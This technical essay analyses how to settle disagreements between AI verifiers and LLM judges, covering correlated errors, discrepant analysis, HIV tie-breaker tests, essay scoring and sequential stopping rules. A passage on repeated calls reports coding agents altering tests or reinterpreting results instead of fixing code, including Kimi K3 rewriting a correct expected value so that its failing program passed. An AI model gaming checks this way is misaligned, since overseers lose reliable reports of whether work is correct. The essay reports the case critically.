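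| Treatment of the 208 splits | Splits decided correctly | Errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Independent third verdict | 87% | 43 |
| Accept every split, no third call | 69% | 80 |
| Third verdict always repeats A | 50% | 120 |

A third call that duplicates A is worse than no third call. Even if it repeats A's verdict on only some items and judges the rest afresh, the operator does better by accepting every split once the repeats exceed 48% of items. Li and Hai's correlations show that repeated calls to one model often exceed that level.

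An operator might mistake a model's repeated verdict for a second opinion because the explanation can differ between calls. Badshah and Sajjad had GPT-3.5 judge the same 100 answers five times. Its verdict on each answer was the same every time, but it often cited different facts in support.

Using a different model for the third call is better, but may still not be good enough. With a latent correlation of 0.6, about the average Li and Hai found across model families, the batch has about 93 errors after the third call. Accepting every split without a third call leaves about 91. On these figures, consulting the third verifier doesn't reduce errors, even though it is as accurate as A and B over the whole batch.

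### Accuracy on disputed cases

The third verifier tends to be less accurate on the cases it is called in to settle. Two competent verifiers tend to split on items that are hard to judge, and those items are hard for the third verifier too. In the correlated example, the third verifier is right on 88% of the whole batch but only about 70% of the splits. GPT-3.5 shows the same pattern in the DAFE data, with an error rate of 5.6% when the main judges agreed and 17.5% when they split.

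An adjudicator should therefore be judged by whether it decides disputed cases better than a fixed default would, not by its overall accuracy. In the running example, 69% of split items are correct, so if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the third verifier has to be right on more than 69% of splits to beat accepting them all. This threshold varies by batch but is never below 50%, because either accepting every split item or rejecting every one will be right at least half the time.

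The citation benchmark by Leung and colleagues includes 378 disputed decisions, 263 about relevance and 115 about factual support. The six panel judges' agreement with the human reviewer ranged from 38% to 85% on the relevance disputes and from 43% to 67% on the support disputes. On each criterion, at least one judge would therefore have settled disputes less accurately than a coin toss.

These percentages somewhat understate the six judges' overall accuracy. The set contains only cases on which they disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong in every case, and the easy cases they all got right are missing. The same handicap applies when an operator asks one of the original verifiers to judge a disputed item again, though it would not apply to a new verifier.

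Leung and colleagues also tested eight judges, two of which had helped to build the answer key, on the full benchmark and on the disputed cases alone. The rankings changed considerably:

| Judge and criterion | F1, all decisions | F1, disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, relevance | 0.908 | 0.832 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, relevance | 0.700 | 0.420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, support | 0.750 | 0.672 |
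| GPT-5.4-mini, support | 0.671 | 0.780 |

All eight judges did worse on the relevance disputes than on the full benchmark. On factual support, three of them did better on the disputes, and GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which had led on the full benchmark. An operator who chose the adjudicator by its overall score would have chosen Opus, even though GPT-5.4-mini was better at settling the factual-support disputes.

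The reversal is only suggestive. The eight judges were already statistically indistinguishable on factual support, and 115 disputes is a small sample. Opus, unlike GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the judges whose disagreements defined the set. F1 also tends to rise with the share of citations that deserve a pass, which for support was only 18.4% overall and probably higher among the disputed citations.

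The relevance disputes most often arose when a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions asked the judges whether the page covered the same topic and also whether it provided "supporting information", which overlaps with the separate test of factual support. As in the Thai bar examination, another judge could only have picked one of the two readings, which would not have removed the ambiguity in the instructions.

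### How many more calls

Even an independent and accurate third verifier may not change the right decision. After a split, the odds that the item is correct are 2.25 to 1. A third verdict of accept raises them to 10.1 to 1, and a reject lowers them to 0.28 to 1. Under the cost-based decision rule, the third call matters only if the cost ratio lies between 0.28 and 10.1.

Suppose a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject. The operator should reject a split item at odds of 2.25, and should still reject it after a third verifier accepts, because the odds rise only to 10.1, below the required 20. One extra call therefore can't change the decision, but two can. If a fourth verifier also accepts, the odds rise to 45.6 and the operator should accept the item.

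At this cost ratio, giving the third verdict final authority is worse than rejecting every split without another call. An operator who adopts the third verdict would accept 142 of the 208 splits, about 13 of them wrongly. The errors on the splits would be equivalent to 270 false rejects, compared with 144 if the operator rejected all 208. Requiring two more accepts before passing a split would reduce the total to about 79.

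A third call can also be useless when a false accept does much less harm than a false reject. If it does a fifth as much harm, the operator should accept every item with odds above 0.2. A split item stays above that level even after a third verifier rejects it, so the call can't change the decision. The habit of adding one more call comes from settings where an odd number of votes avoids ties. The number of calls should instead be set by a stopping rule that accounts for the harm each kind of error does and how far each verdict moves the odds.

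### Errors that nobody disputes

A third verdict on the splits cannot correct errors that A and B share. In the running example, they agree on the wrong verdict for 16 items, and those errors would remain even if a perfect adjudicator settled all 208 splits correctly. With a latent correlation of 0.6, the shared errors rise to 51, more than half of the 93 errors that remain after the third call.

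Badshah and Sajjad describe errors of this kind in FreshQA, a dataset about recent and changing facts, where judges tended to accept outdated answers. In one case, an answer dated the last football game between the Patriots and the Dolphins to January 1, 2023. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but the judge accepted the answer on the grounds that the dates matched. If both main judges make that mistake, the third never receives the item.

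Some evidence suggests that agreement can be safe. In the DAFE figures above, only 0.6% of the agreed verdicts were wrong. In the citation benchmark, a person reviewed all 870 unanimous decisions and confirmed them. But the DAFE judges had reference answers, and the citation panel had six members. The reviewer also saw the panel's decisions before judging them, which is less demanding than blind review.

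When false accepts are much worse than false rejects, the next call can be more useful on an item that both verifiers accepted than on one that split them. Items that both A and B accept have odds of 81 to 1 of being correct. If a third verifier rejects one of them, the odds fall to 10.1 to 1, so if a false accept is 20 times as bad as a false reject, the operator should now reject the item. The table compares the rules at that ratio. It measures the total harm from errors in units of one false reject and leaves out the price of the calls.

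| Rule | Expected calls | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if A and B both accept | 2,000 | 312 |
| Third verdict decides the splits | 2,208 | 438 |
| Third verifier must confirm every double accept | 2,656 | 249 |
| Splits need two further accepts | 2,350 | 247 |

The usual practice is the most harmful of the four rules, even though it uses more calls than the simplest one. The last two rules do about the same amount of harm, but one limits it by catching wrong items that both verifiers accepted, and the other by recovering correct items that one verifier rejected.

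### Calling again until something accepts

All the calculations so far assume that the operator decides on the calls before seeing how they turn out. If the operator keeps calling until a verifier accepts, the last verdict no longer means what it appears to mean. A verifier like A accepts wrong work on 20% of independent calls, so the chance that a wrong item gets at least one accept in $n$ calls is

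$$1 - 0.8^n.$$

The chance that a wrong item passes at least once is 20% for one call, 36% for two, 49% for three, 67% for five and 89% for ten. With up to five calls, about 134 of the 200 wrong items in the batch would pass, compared with 40 after a single call. Almost all the correct items would pass as well, so the verifier would filter out very little.

The record of earlier calls shows how misleading the final accept can be. If an item gets four rejects and then an accept, its odds of being correct are

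$$4 \times \frac{4.5}{8^4} \approx 0.0044,$$

or less than half of one percent. An operator who reported only the final accept would calculate odds of 4 × 4.5 = 18, which is a probability of 95%. The extra calls did produce useful evidence, and it pointed overwhelmingly the other way.

If a verifier always repeats its verdict, calling it again won't change the result, but an operator could still get an accept by rewording the instructions or switching to a more lenient model.

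An agent can do much the same by altering the check. In 12% of the failed programs that Hamdi and colleagues analysed, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or reinterpreting its result instead of correcting the code. In one run, Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value for a material's stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. Its tests then passed, but the program failed three of the five benchmark checks.

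Some repeated calls are legitimate. Hamdi and colleagues retried their judges, up to three attempts, when a request failed or the reply was not in a valid form. That rule doesn't depend on which label the judge would give, so it doesn't favour any outcome. Rechecking work after a revision is also legitimate, provided the earlier objections still have to be met. Their separate testing agent kept its tests and reran them on each new version of a program. In one run, the third version passed all 27 accumulated tests, with none withdrawn, and then passed the independent evaluation. Even so, 16 of the 170 programs that the testing agents approved were wrong.

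### Replies in defence of the practice

A dispute has to end somehow, which is a good reason to fix a rule in advance. A third verdict is a definite rule, but a default is equally definite and needs no further call. The third verdict is therefore justified only if it is more accurate than the default.

The comparison with human annotation is a stronger defence, but it holds only when the third verifier has better evidence or greater skill than the first two. An expert brought in to settle a disagreement is supposed to know more than the original annotators, and a third call to a similar model lacks that advantage. If the third verifier is better, the operator should be able to show it on cases with known answers.

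Defenders can also point out, correctly, that a stronger model may be accurate enough that correlated errors hardly matter. If the third verifier is right on 95% of the splits, the operator doesn't need to measure its correlation with A and B separately, because that figure already includes the effect of any shared errors. The operator would also find out from this measurement if a strong model does badly on disputes. But the operator can't assume that a stronger model will be this accurate in practice on work such as mathematical proofs.

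A third call is worth testing before it is used, even though it costs little, because the price of the call is rarely the main expense. In the running example, a duplicate of A adds 40 errors to the 80 that the operator would have had by accepting every split. If each error costs more than a few cents, those 40 errors cost far more than the calls.

### When a single third call is justified

A single third verdict is a reasonable way to settle a split when the following conditions hold:

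- *The call can change the decision.* The cost ratio lies between the odds after a third reject and the odds after a third accept, which are 0.28 and 10.1 in the running example.
- *The third verifier beats the default on disputed cases.* With equal costs, it must be right on more splits than the better of accepting them all and rejecting them all. With unequal costs, the operator should compare the total cost of the errors instead.
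- *The dispute has an answer that the verifier can find.* If the verifiers differ because the criterion is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite the criterion before another verdict will help.
- *The operator fixes the procedure in advance.* This includes which verifier to call, what to show it and when to stop. The operator also keeps every verdict, including the ones that lost.
- *Something else covers the agreed verdicts.* The operator checks a sample of them against known answers, or has evidence from similar work that they are rarely wrong.

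Testing the second condition requires labelled splits, and the number depends on how much the third verifier improves on the default. Suppose the default is right on 69% of splits. If the third verifier is right on 87%, as in the independent example, about 50 labelled splits give a 90% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. If it is right on only 75%, the operator would need about 500. When a sample of 50 is inconclusive, the third call probably offers little improvement, and the operator can use the default until there is better evidence.

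## How the tie-break rule changes reported results

A tie-break rule settles individual items, but it also changes the summary figures that people quote afterwards, such as the share of a batch that passed or a model's score on a benchmark. In the running example, 80% of the work is correct. The reported pass rate depends on how the operator treats the 208 splits:

| Treatment of the splits | Items that pass | Reported pass rate |
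|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers must accept | 656 of 1,000 | 65.6% |
| A third call repeats A's verdict | 760 of 1,000 | 76.0% |
| An independent third verifier decides | 798 of 1,000 | 79.8% |
| The operator drops the splits | 656 of 792 | 82.8% |
| One accept is enough | 864 of 1,000 | 86.4% |

The highest and lowest figures are 20.8 points apart, which is exactly the split rate, because one rule fails every split and the other passes them all. The effect can be just as large on real data. In the Office benchmark of Shaik and colleagues, Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.0% of claims. With only those two judges, about 42% of the claims would have passed if both had to accept, and about 64% if one acceptance were enough.

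The independent third verifier comes closest to the true 80%, but partly because the procedure's 21 false accepts nearly offset its 22 false rejects. These errors cancel only when about 79% of the batch is correct. If 20% were correct, the same procedure would report 28%, and if 95% were correct, it would report 93%. It would therefore understate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

Dropping the splits gives an accurate figure for the remaining items, but not for the full batch the operator set out to measure. Of the 792 items that remain, 656 are actually correct. Only 69% of the splits are correct, so removing them raises the share of correct items. Inspect leaves ties unscored by default, which can have this effect.

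The choice of rule matters much less if the operator knows the verifiers' error rates. Jain and colleagues' calibration formula works for a combination of verifiers as well as for a single judge. Requiring two accepts passes 81% of correct work and 4% of wrong work, and 65.6% of all items, so the corrected share of correct work is (0.656 − 0.04)/(0.81 − 0.04), or 80%. The other rules that decide every item give the same figure after correction. Measuring the error rates is difficult, because a common shortcut makes verifiers look more accurate than they are.

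### Rechecking only the disputed cases

One shortcut for evaluating a new verifier is to compare it with an existing one and have an expert settle only the items on which they differ. In medicine this is called *discrepant analysis*. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes its use in laboratory testing. Each specimen gets the new test and an established one, and gets a confirmatory test only if the two disagree. Researchers then score the new test against the corrected results.

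Suppose A is the established verifier, B is the new one, and a perfect adjudicator settles the 208 items out of 1,000 on which they disagree. The other 792 all count as correct, and the adjudicator sides with B on half of the 208. B therefore appears to be right on 896 items, an accuracy of 89.6%. Its true accuracy is 88.0%, because A and B were both wrong on 16 of the items they agreed on, which the adjudicator never saw.

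Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, warned of this bias in studies of DNA-based tests for chlamydia. He found that the estimates were too high even when a perfect test resolved the disagreements, so a better adjudicator doesn't remove the bias.

Correlated errors widen the gap between B's apparent and true accuracy. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, A and B share 57 errors, and B's apparent accuracy rises to 93.7% while its true accuracy stays at 88.0%.

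Scoring a judge against the majority verdict of its own panel also inflates its measured accuracy, because the judge's own vote helps determine the majority. If a third verifier with the same error rates joins A and B and all three err independently, B matches the majority on 89.6% of items, the same figure as before.

Discrepant analysis also had defenders. In *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), Green, Black and Johnson compared it with treating the established test as always correct. For chlamydia, the established test was cell culture, which can miss infections that a DNA-based test finds. They concluded that discrepant analysis caused only a small bias in the new test's estimated specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, and that this bias was generally smaller than the bias from relying on culture.

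In the running example, this defence works when errors are independent but fails when they are correlated:

| Estimate of B's accuracy | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat A as always correct | 79.2% | 87.3% |
| Recheck only the splits | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| True accuracy | 88.0% | 88.0% |

If A and B make errors independently, treating A as correct counts A's mistakes against B, so rechecking the cases where they disagree gives a much better estimate of B's accuracy. If their errors are correlated, the mistakes they share make B look better and offset most of that unfair penalty. Rechecking the disagreements then removes only the penalty, so B still gets undeserved credit for the shared mistakes. An operator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the errors are correlated.

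Green and colleagues were less confident about the estimate of sensitivity, the share of infected people that the new test detects. They concluded that the estimate's accuracy depended critically on whether culture ever gave a false positive, because the version of discrepant analysis they studied rechecks only specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture. If culture gives a false positive and the new test is correctly negative, the specimen is not rechecked, and the new test is wrongly counted as having missed an infection.

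In the running example, these errors make B look worse on correct work and slightly better on wrong work. If a perfect adjudicator rechecks only the items that B accepts and A rejects, B appears to accept 87.5% of correct work (the true rate is 90%) and reject 81.0% of wrong work (the true rate is 80%).

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the defence and used a published example to show that the overestimates could be large enough to matter clinically. He also objected on principle to letting a new test help determine who really has the disease. Discrepant analysis does this because the new test's results determine which specimens get another test.

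That objection is decisive against using the method to estimate how accurate a verifier is. But the method can still show which of two verifiers is more accurate. When both give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference between them:

$$\text{accuracy of B} - \text{accuracy of A} = \frac{\text{splits B got right} - \text{splits A got right}}{\text{all items}}.$$

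In the example, each verifier is right on 104 splits, and the formula correctly gives a difference of zero. The formula requires an accurate adjudicator but no information about the agreed verdicts.

The US Food and Drug Administration singled out the practice in its guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* sensibly reports what an investigation of the discrepancies found, without using the findings to recalculate the test's performance. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* does report a second figure after 62 discrepant results were rechecked. The panel's agreement with the comparison tests on positive results rose to 95.3%, even though 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved. Such a revised figure is not equivalent to a result in which every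 specimen had the same chance of correction.

### Relabelling where AI judges and the answer key differ

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper commercial AI judge that returns a probability for each label and no explanation. They were mainly interested in passing JEV's uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra, but they also suspected that some of the benchmark labels were wrong, so they rechecked part of the answer key.

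From 990 items, the researchers took all 163 on which at least one of the two judges disagreed with the supplied label, plus 20 on which both agreed with it. A team member relabelled all 183 without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts, and without knowing which items were disputed. Claude Fable 5.1 then labelled them separately, and one of the study's authors made the final decision on the 39 items where it and the team member disagreed.

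The new labels favoured GPT-6 on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Judges disagreed | Reviewer sided with JEV / GPT-6 / neither | JEV's lead, supplied labels | JEV's lead, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 240 | 10 | 2 / 8 / 0 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |
| RewardBench | 400 | 29 | 5 / 17 / 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 69 | 1 / 57 / 11 | −14.6 points | −16.0 points |

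Results changed most on HaluEval, which tests whether an answer follows from the evidence provided. On the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. After relabelling, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%, so JEV's 0.8-point lead became a 2.5-point lead for GPT-6. Most of the rise in both scores came from 24 items on which both judges had contradicted the original label and the reviewer agreed with them.

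The leads in the last column are more trustworthy than the new scores because they depend only on items where the two judges disagreed, and Li and colleagues had a person review all of those. On RewardBench, for example, JEV won 5 of the disputes and GPT-6 won 17. The difference is 12 of 400 items, which gives GPT-6 its 3-point lead.

The new scores, by contrast, have the bias that Hadgu described. Both judges matched the supplied label on 204 of the HaluEval items, and the reviewer checked only six of these. If 5% of the 204 labels were wrong, correcting them would lower both scores by about 4 points and leave GPT-6's lead unchanged. Li and colleagues say that their audit of the benchmarks is not random.

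The relabelling has the same problem. The author reviewed only the items where the team member and Claude Fable 5.1 differed, so any mistake they shared became the final label. The two differed on 21 of 50 RewardBench items, which suggests that some of those labels were matters of judgement. JudgeBench is much less doubtful, because the reviewer favoured GPT-6 by 57 disputes to 1.

### Sampling the agreed cases

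The bias disappears if the operator also checks a random sample of the agreed verdicts. Let $e$ be the share of errors in that sample. If B is right on $R$ of the splits, the estimate of its accuracy on $N$ items becomes

$$\frac{(\text{agreed verdicts}) \times (1-e) + R}{N}.$$

In the running example, a random sample of 100 agreed verdicts would contain about two errors, so the estimate is (792 × 0.98 + 104)/1,000, or 88.0%. If A and B had correlated errors, the sample would contain about six or seven errors, and the formula would again give roughly 88%.

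A sample of 100 removes the bias but leaves much uncertainty. Two errors in 100 are compatible with an error rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so B's accuracy could be between 84% and 89%. Checking 400 would narrow this to roughly 87% to 89%. Among the 20 agreed items that Li and colleagues checked, the reviewer confirmed 18 labels and reached no firm decision on two. Finding no clear errors among 20 items is reassuring, but it would still happen about one time in twenty if 14% of the labels were wrong.

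The reviewer should not know which items came from the agreed group, because someone who expects a unanimous verdict to be right may check it less carefully. Li and colleagues avoided this by mixing the two groups and hiding the judges' verdicts.

### Tie-breaker tests for HIV

A study of HIV testing in Ethiopia used this kind of sampling to evaluate a tie-breaking third test. Ethiopia's national procedure used rapid tests for antibodies in the blood. If the first test was positive, the clinic ran a second, and if the second was negative, a third test decided the diagnosis.

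In *Evaluation of HIV testing algorithms in Ethiopia*, Shanks, Siddiqui and colleagues (2015) took every sample that was positive on the first test and every tenth sample that was negative. They ran all three rapid tests on each one and compared the results with more reliable laboratory methods. In the analysis, they gave the negative samples extra weight to represent those left out.

Of the 2,620 people in the study, 203 had HIV. The tie-breaker procedure identified all 203 but also wrongly diagnosed 16 uninfected people. Requiring both of the first two tests to be positive still identified all 203 and wrongly diagnosed only one person.

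On its own, the third test correctly cleared 99.0% of uninfected people. The first two tests disagreed on 22 people, none of whom had HIV. If the third test's errors had been independent of the other tests' errors, it would have been expected to misdiagnose fewer than one of these people. It misdiagnosed 15, giving it an accuracy of 32% on the disputed cases. Treating every disputed case as negative would have classified all 22 correctly.

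Shanks and colleagues attribute the errors to cross-reactivity, in which the tests respond to antibodies or proteins unrelated to HIV. Disagreement between two rapid tests is a sign of cross-reactivity, and a third rapid test is likely to respond to the same substances.

After the second and third tests were swapped, the tie-breaker procedure still gave 16 false diagnoses, because two positive results out of three are enough in either order. All 16 people now tested positive on the first two tests, so they never received the tie-breaker test. The new tie-breaker was right on all nine disputes that did reach it, so an operator who measured only its accuracy on disputes would have thought the procedure was working perfectly.

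The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend the tie-breaker method, although Shanks and colleagues note that many authorities believed it did. According to their summary, WHO's 2012 guidance called for two tests where more than 5% of people have HIV. Where fewer do, it called for three tests in series, a diagnosis of HIV only if all three were positive, and further testing for anyone with two positive results out of three. *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa*, a study of six testing sites, reports that many countries were still using two-out-of-three rules.

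Other field studies that Shanks and colleagues cite found even higher error rates:

- In the Rakai district of Uganda, 129 of 295 positive diagnoses from a tie-breaker procedure were false.
- Baveewo, Kamya and colleagues (2012), in *Potential for false positive HIV test results*, studied another Ugandan programme that reported people as HIV-positive after two positive tests out of three. Further testing found that 14 of 29 such people were not infected.
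- In Zambia and Rwanda, 17 of 37 people with two positive results out of three did not have HIV.

Two tests could also agree and both be wrong. Klarkowski, Wazome and colleagues (2009) retested people in eastern Congo who were positive on two rapid tests (*The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test*). About one in ten of those double positives was false, according to the figures Shanks and colleagues tabulate.

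In Ethiopia, Shanks and colleagues added a different kind of test to the tie-breaker procedure. It checks for antibodies to several HIV proteins separately, costs $5 and takes two hours. Adding it eliminated the false diagnoses but left six people with an unclear result, five of whom turned out to be infected. Those six would have to return for more testing.

AI verifiers resemble HIV tests in one respect, because a third model may share the weakness that misled one of the first two. But treating every dispute as negative does not carry over to AI verifiers. That rule worked in Ethiopia because most people tested were uninfected and the rapid tests almost never missed an infection. In the running example, it would mostly reject correct work. Waiting also helps in HIV testing, since a recently infected person may test negative now and positive a few weeks later. Waiting does not change whether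 a proof or program is correct, although better ways of checking it may become available.

### A third rater for essays

Essay examiners have a similar problem, but with scores instead of accept-or-reject verdicts. Two raters score each essay, and a third reads it if their scores are too far apart. Suppose the first two give 2 and 5 out of 6 and the third gives 4. Three common rules produce different final scores. Averaging all three scores gives 3.67, averaging the third with the nearer of the first two gives 4.5, and using only the third gives 4.

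These methods always agree when the only possible verdicts are accept and reject. Suppose A accepts, B rejects and the third verifier accepts. Counting an accept as 1 and a reject as 0, the average is above one half, so the result is an accept. Choosing whichever of the first two verdicts is nearer to the third also gives an accept, as does using the third verdict as the replacement. The choice of method matters only for verifiers that give scores or use several ordered labels.

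To compare the methods with a simple model, assume that all three raters are equally accurate and that their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of the final score when the first two raters differ by two or three points.

| Final score | First two differ by 2 | First two differ by 3 |
|---|---|---|
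| Average of all three | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of the first two, no third rater | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Third score with the nearer one | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Third score alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under these assumptions, averaging all three scores is clearly best. Replacing the first two scores with the third is worse than not calling the third rater, because it discards two ratings that were each as good as the new one. Pairing the third score with the nearer of the first two also does badly, because when the third rater happens to score too high, the method keeps the higher of the first two scores and discards the one that would have balanced them.

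The first two rows don't change with the size of the disagreement because, when errors are normally distributed, the gap between two ratings is unrelated to how far their average is from the truth.

Different assumptions can reverse the ranking. Suppose an essay deserves a 5 and two raters give it that score, but the other opens the wrong file and gives it a 1. Averaging all three scores gives 3.67, while both of the other methods give 5. Averaging the third score with the nearer of the first two makes sense when large disagreements usually come from blunders. Replacing both scores with the third is better suited to cases where the third rater is much more accurate; in the model above, it beats averaging all three only if that rater's typical error is less than half that of the others.

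The same reasoning applies to LLM judges that give scores. If a judge has misread the file or scored the wrong answer, the operator should remove that score instead of averaging it in. If the judges have understood the work but weigh its strengths differently, an average preserves more of the information. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging, just as they do for votes. Averaging suits essays better than proofs. An average of 3.67 can describe an essay of middling quality, but a proof is either valid or invalid, so averaging one judge's 0 with another's 1 does not describe it.

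Discarding the more distant score can also inflate the reported agreement between verifiers. If the operator calculates agreement from the two remaining scores, the calculation leaves out the original disagreements. When the only possible scores are accept and reject, the two remaining scores always match, so the reported agreement would be 100% however unreliable the verifiers were.

### What to report

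A report that gives a score from several verifiers should also state how often the verifiers disagreed, which tie-break rule was used, and what the score would have been under the main alternative rules. For the running example, two sentences are enough: "The two verifiers disagreed on 20.8% of items, and a third verifier decided those cases. The pass rate was 79.8%; it would have been 65.6% if every disputed item had failed and 86.4% if every one had passed."

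When the report compares several models, it should give these figures for each one, because verifiers may disagree about one model's work more often than another's. Suppose both verifiers accept 70% of model X's answers and split on 10%, while for model Y they both accept 65% and split on 21%. X leads by 70% to 65% if both must accept, but Y leads by 86% to 80% if one acceptance is enough. A reader who sees only one pair of figures can't tell that the ranking depends on the rule.

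The operator should choose the tie-break rule before seeing the scores, and report how many items the final score leaves out because of ties or failed calls. If someone rechecked part of the answer key, the operator should also report how they chose those items, how many of them the verifiers had agreed on, and what the scores were before the corrections. Publishing the individual verdicts would let readers apply a different rule.

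## Which cases to escalate, and when to stop asking

An *escalation policy* determines which cases get a more expensive check, and it has three parts. The *trigger* is the condition for escalating a case, such as a split between two verifiers or a confidence score below 0.9. The *destination* is the stronger model, tool or person that receives the case. The *fallback* sets the outcome when the destination has no capacity left or can't resolve the case.

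Operators easily forget that they need a default for split cases that nobody reviews. In the running example, there are 208 splits and the reviewer has time for 100. Suppose the reviewer is always right and the two kinds of error are equally harmful. Reviewing 100 splits corrects about 31 errors, and the operator accepts the other 108 by default, about 33 of them wrongly. The operator should mark those 108 as unreviewed.

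### What a check is worth

Let $L_0$ be the expected cost of error if the operator makes the best decision now, and $L_1$ the expected cost if the operator first runs the check and then makes the best decision for whatever it returns. The operator should escalate when

$$L_0 - L_1 > \text{price of the check},$$

where the price includes the delay and the reviewer's time.

Suppose any error costs one dollar. After a split, the best immediate decision is to accept, which is wrong 31% of the time, so $L_0$ is 31 cents. An independent third verifier like A and B would reduce the expected cost to 13 cents, so consulting it is worth up to 18 cents. If A and B both accepted the item, consulting a third verifier is worth nothing, because the item would still be more likely correct than wrong after a reject, and the operator would accept it anyway.

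No check can be worth more than $L_0$, since a perfect check only removes the errors that remain. This gives a quick way to rank cases. The table shows the value of a perfect check in units of one false reject:

| Verdicts of A and B | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 20 | Cost ratio 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Split | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both reject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

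The items on which the two verifiers disagree are usually the best ones to escalate first. But once a false accept is more than about 57 times as bad as a false reject, a perfect reviewer does more good on the items that both verifiers accepted.

When reviewers are scarce, the operator should take cases in descending order of expected gain per minute of review. Reviewing one case then means giving up the gain from the best case left in the queue, and that gain can be worth much more than the reviewer's wage.

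### Asking again until the evidence is strong enough

The principled form of "ask again" is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for wartime inspection work and published in 1945. The operator chooses two limits in advance: $\alpha$, the acceptable chance of accepting a wrong item, and $\beta$, the acceptable chance of rejecting a correct one. After each call, the operator adds the log likelihood ratio of the new verdict to a running total:

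$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(v_i \mid \text{correct})}{P(v_i \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The operator accepts the item once $S_n$ reaches $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, rejects it once $S_n$ falls to $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, and otherwise makes another call. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer calls on average.

With verifiers like A and B, an accept adds 1.50 and a reject subtracts 2.08. If both limits are 2%, the bounds are +3.89 and −3.89. Three accepts in a row settle an item, as do two rejects in a row at the start. One accept and one reject leave the total at −0.58, so the operator keeps going. The table compares the test with majority votes that stop as soon as the outcome is certain, assuming independent errors:

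| Rule | Expected calls | Errors per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 2,208 | 43 |
| Majority of five | 3,382 | 18 |
| Wald's test, 2% limits | about 3,640 | 13 |
| Majority of seven | 4,537 | 9 |

The saving over an early-stopping majority vote is modest here. The larger benefit is that the operator sets the two error limits separately and fixes both bounds in advance. Repeating calls until a verifier accepts amounts to running the test with no lower bound.

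All of this assumes that errors are independent across calls. Suppose every call goes to verifier A, and A always gives the same verdict on the same item. If A accepts a wrong item once, it accepts it three times, and the total crosses the upper bound. The test then accepts 20% of wrong items instead of at most 2%. It makes the same 120 errors as a single pass by A, but uses 2,760 calls.

The correct version conditions each verdict on the earlier ones:

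$$\ln\frac{P(v_n \mid \text{correct},\, v_1,\dots,v_{n-1})}{P(v_n \mid \text{wrong},\, v_1,\dots,v_{n-1})}.$$

A guaranteed repeat has probability 1 in both cases, so it adds nothing. In the example from Han's study of serial checks, where no check rejects correct work, the first pass adds 1.20, the second 0.67 and the third 0.48. Later passes add less because the wrong answers that survive are the ones the checks tend to miss. Estimating these conditional probabilities requires labelled items.

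The corrected total sometimes cannot reach the bound, however many calls the operator makes. If a verifier accepts all correct work but always misses the same 5% of wrong items, the likelihood ratio from repeated accepts never exceeds 20, so the total stays below 3.0, short of the required 3.89. A sequential test therefore needs a maximum number of calls, after which the case goes to a different kind of check. The operator should stop earlier if the next call would cost more than its expected gain.

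### Trust or Escalate

Many judges return a confidence score with each verdict, so an operator can decide whether to escalate after a single call. But it is hard to know how often a verdict scored 0.9 is right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that uses labelled data to set the score below which a case is escalated, and gives a guarantee about the verdicts above that cut-off. The judges in the paper chose the better of two responses, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the human label.

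The method has three steps.

1. *Estimate confidence with simulated annotators.* The operator asks the same model for a verdict several times, each time showing it a few preferences from a different human annotator. The confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the winning response. In the main experiments there were five simulated annotators with five examples each.
2. *Calibrate a threshold.* On a few hundred labelled pairs, the operator starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people above it. From that count the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. The operator then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the chosen limit.
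3. *Build a cascade.* The cheapest judge goes first. Pairs below its threshold go to the next judge, which has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. If the last judge is also unsure, the pair stays open.

The second step uses the upper bound because the raw disagreement rate can be low by luck. Suppose 200 labelled pairs lie above a threshold and the limit is 10%. With 12 disagreements (6%), the 90% upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 (8%), the bound is about 11%, so it fails.

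The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of labelled pairs,

$$P(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{some judge decides the pair}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

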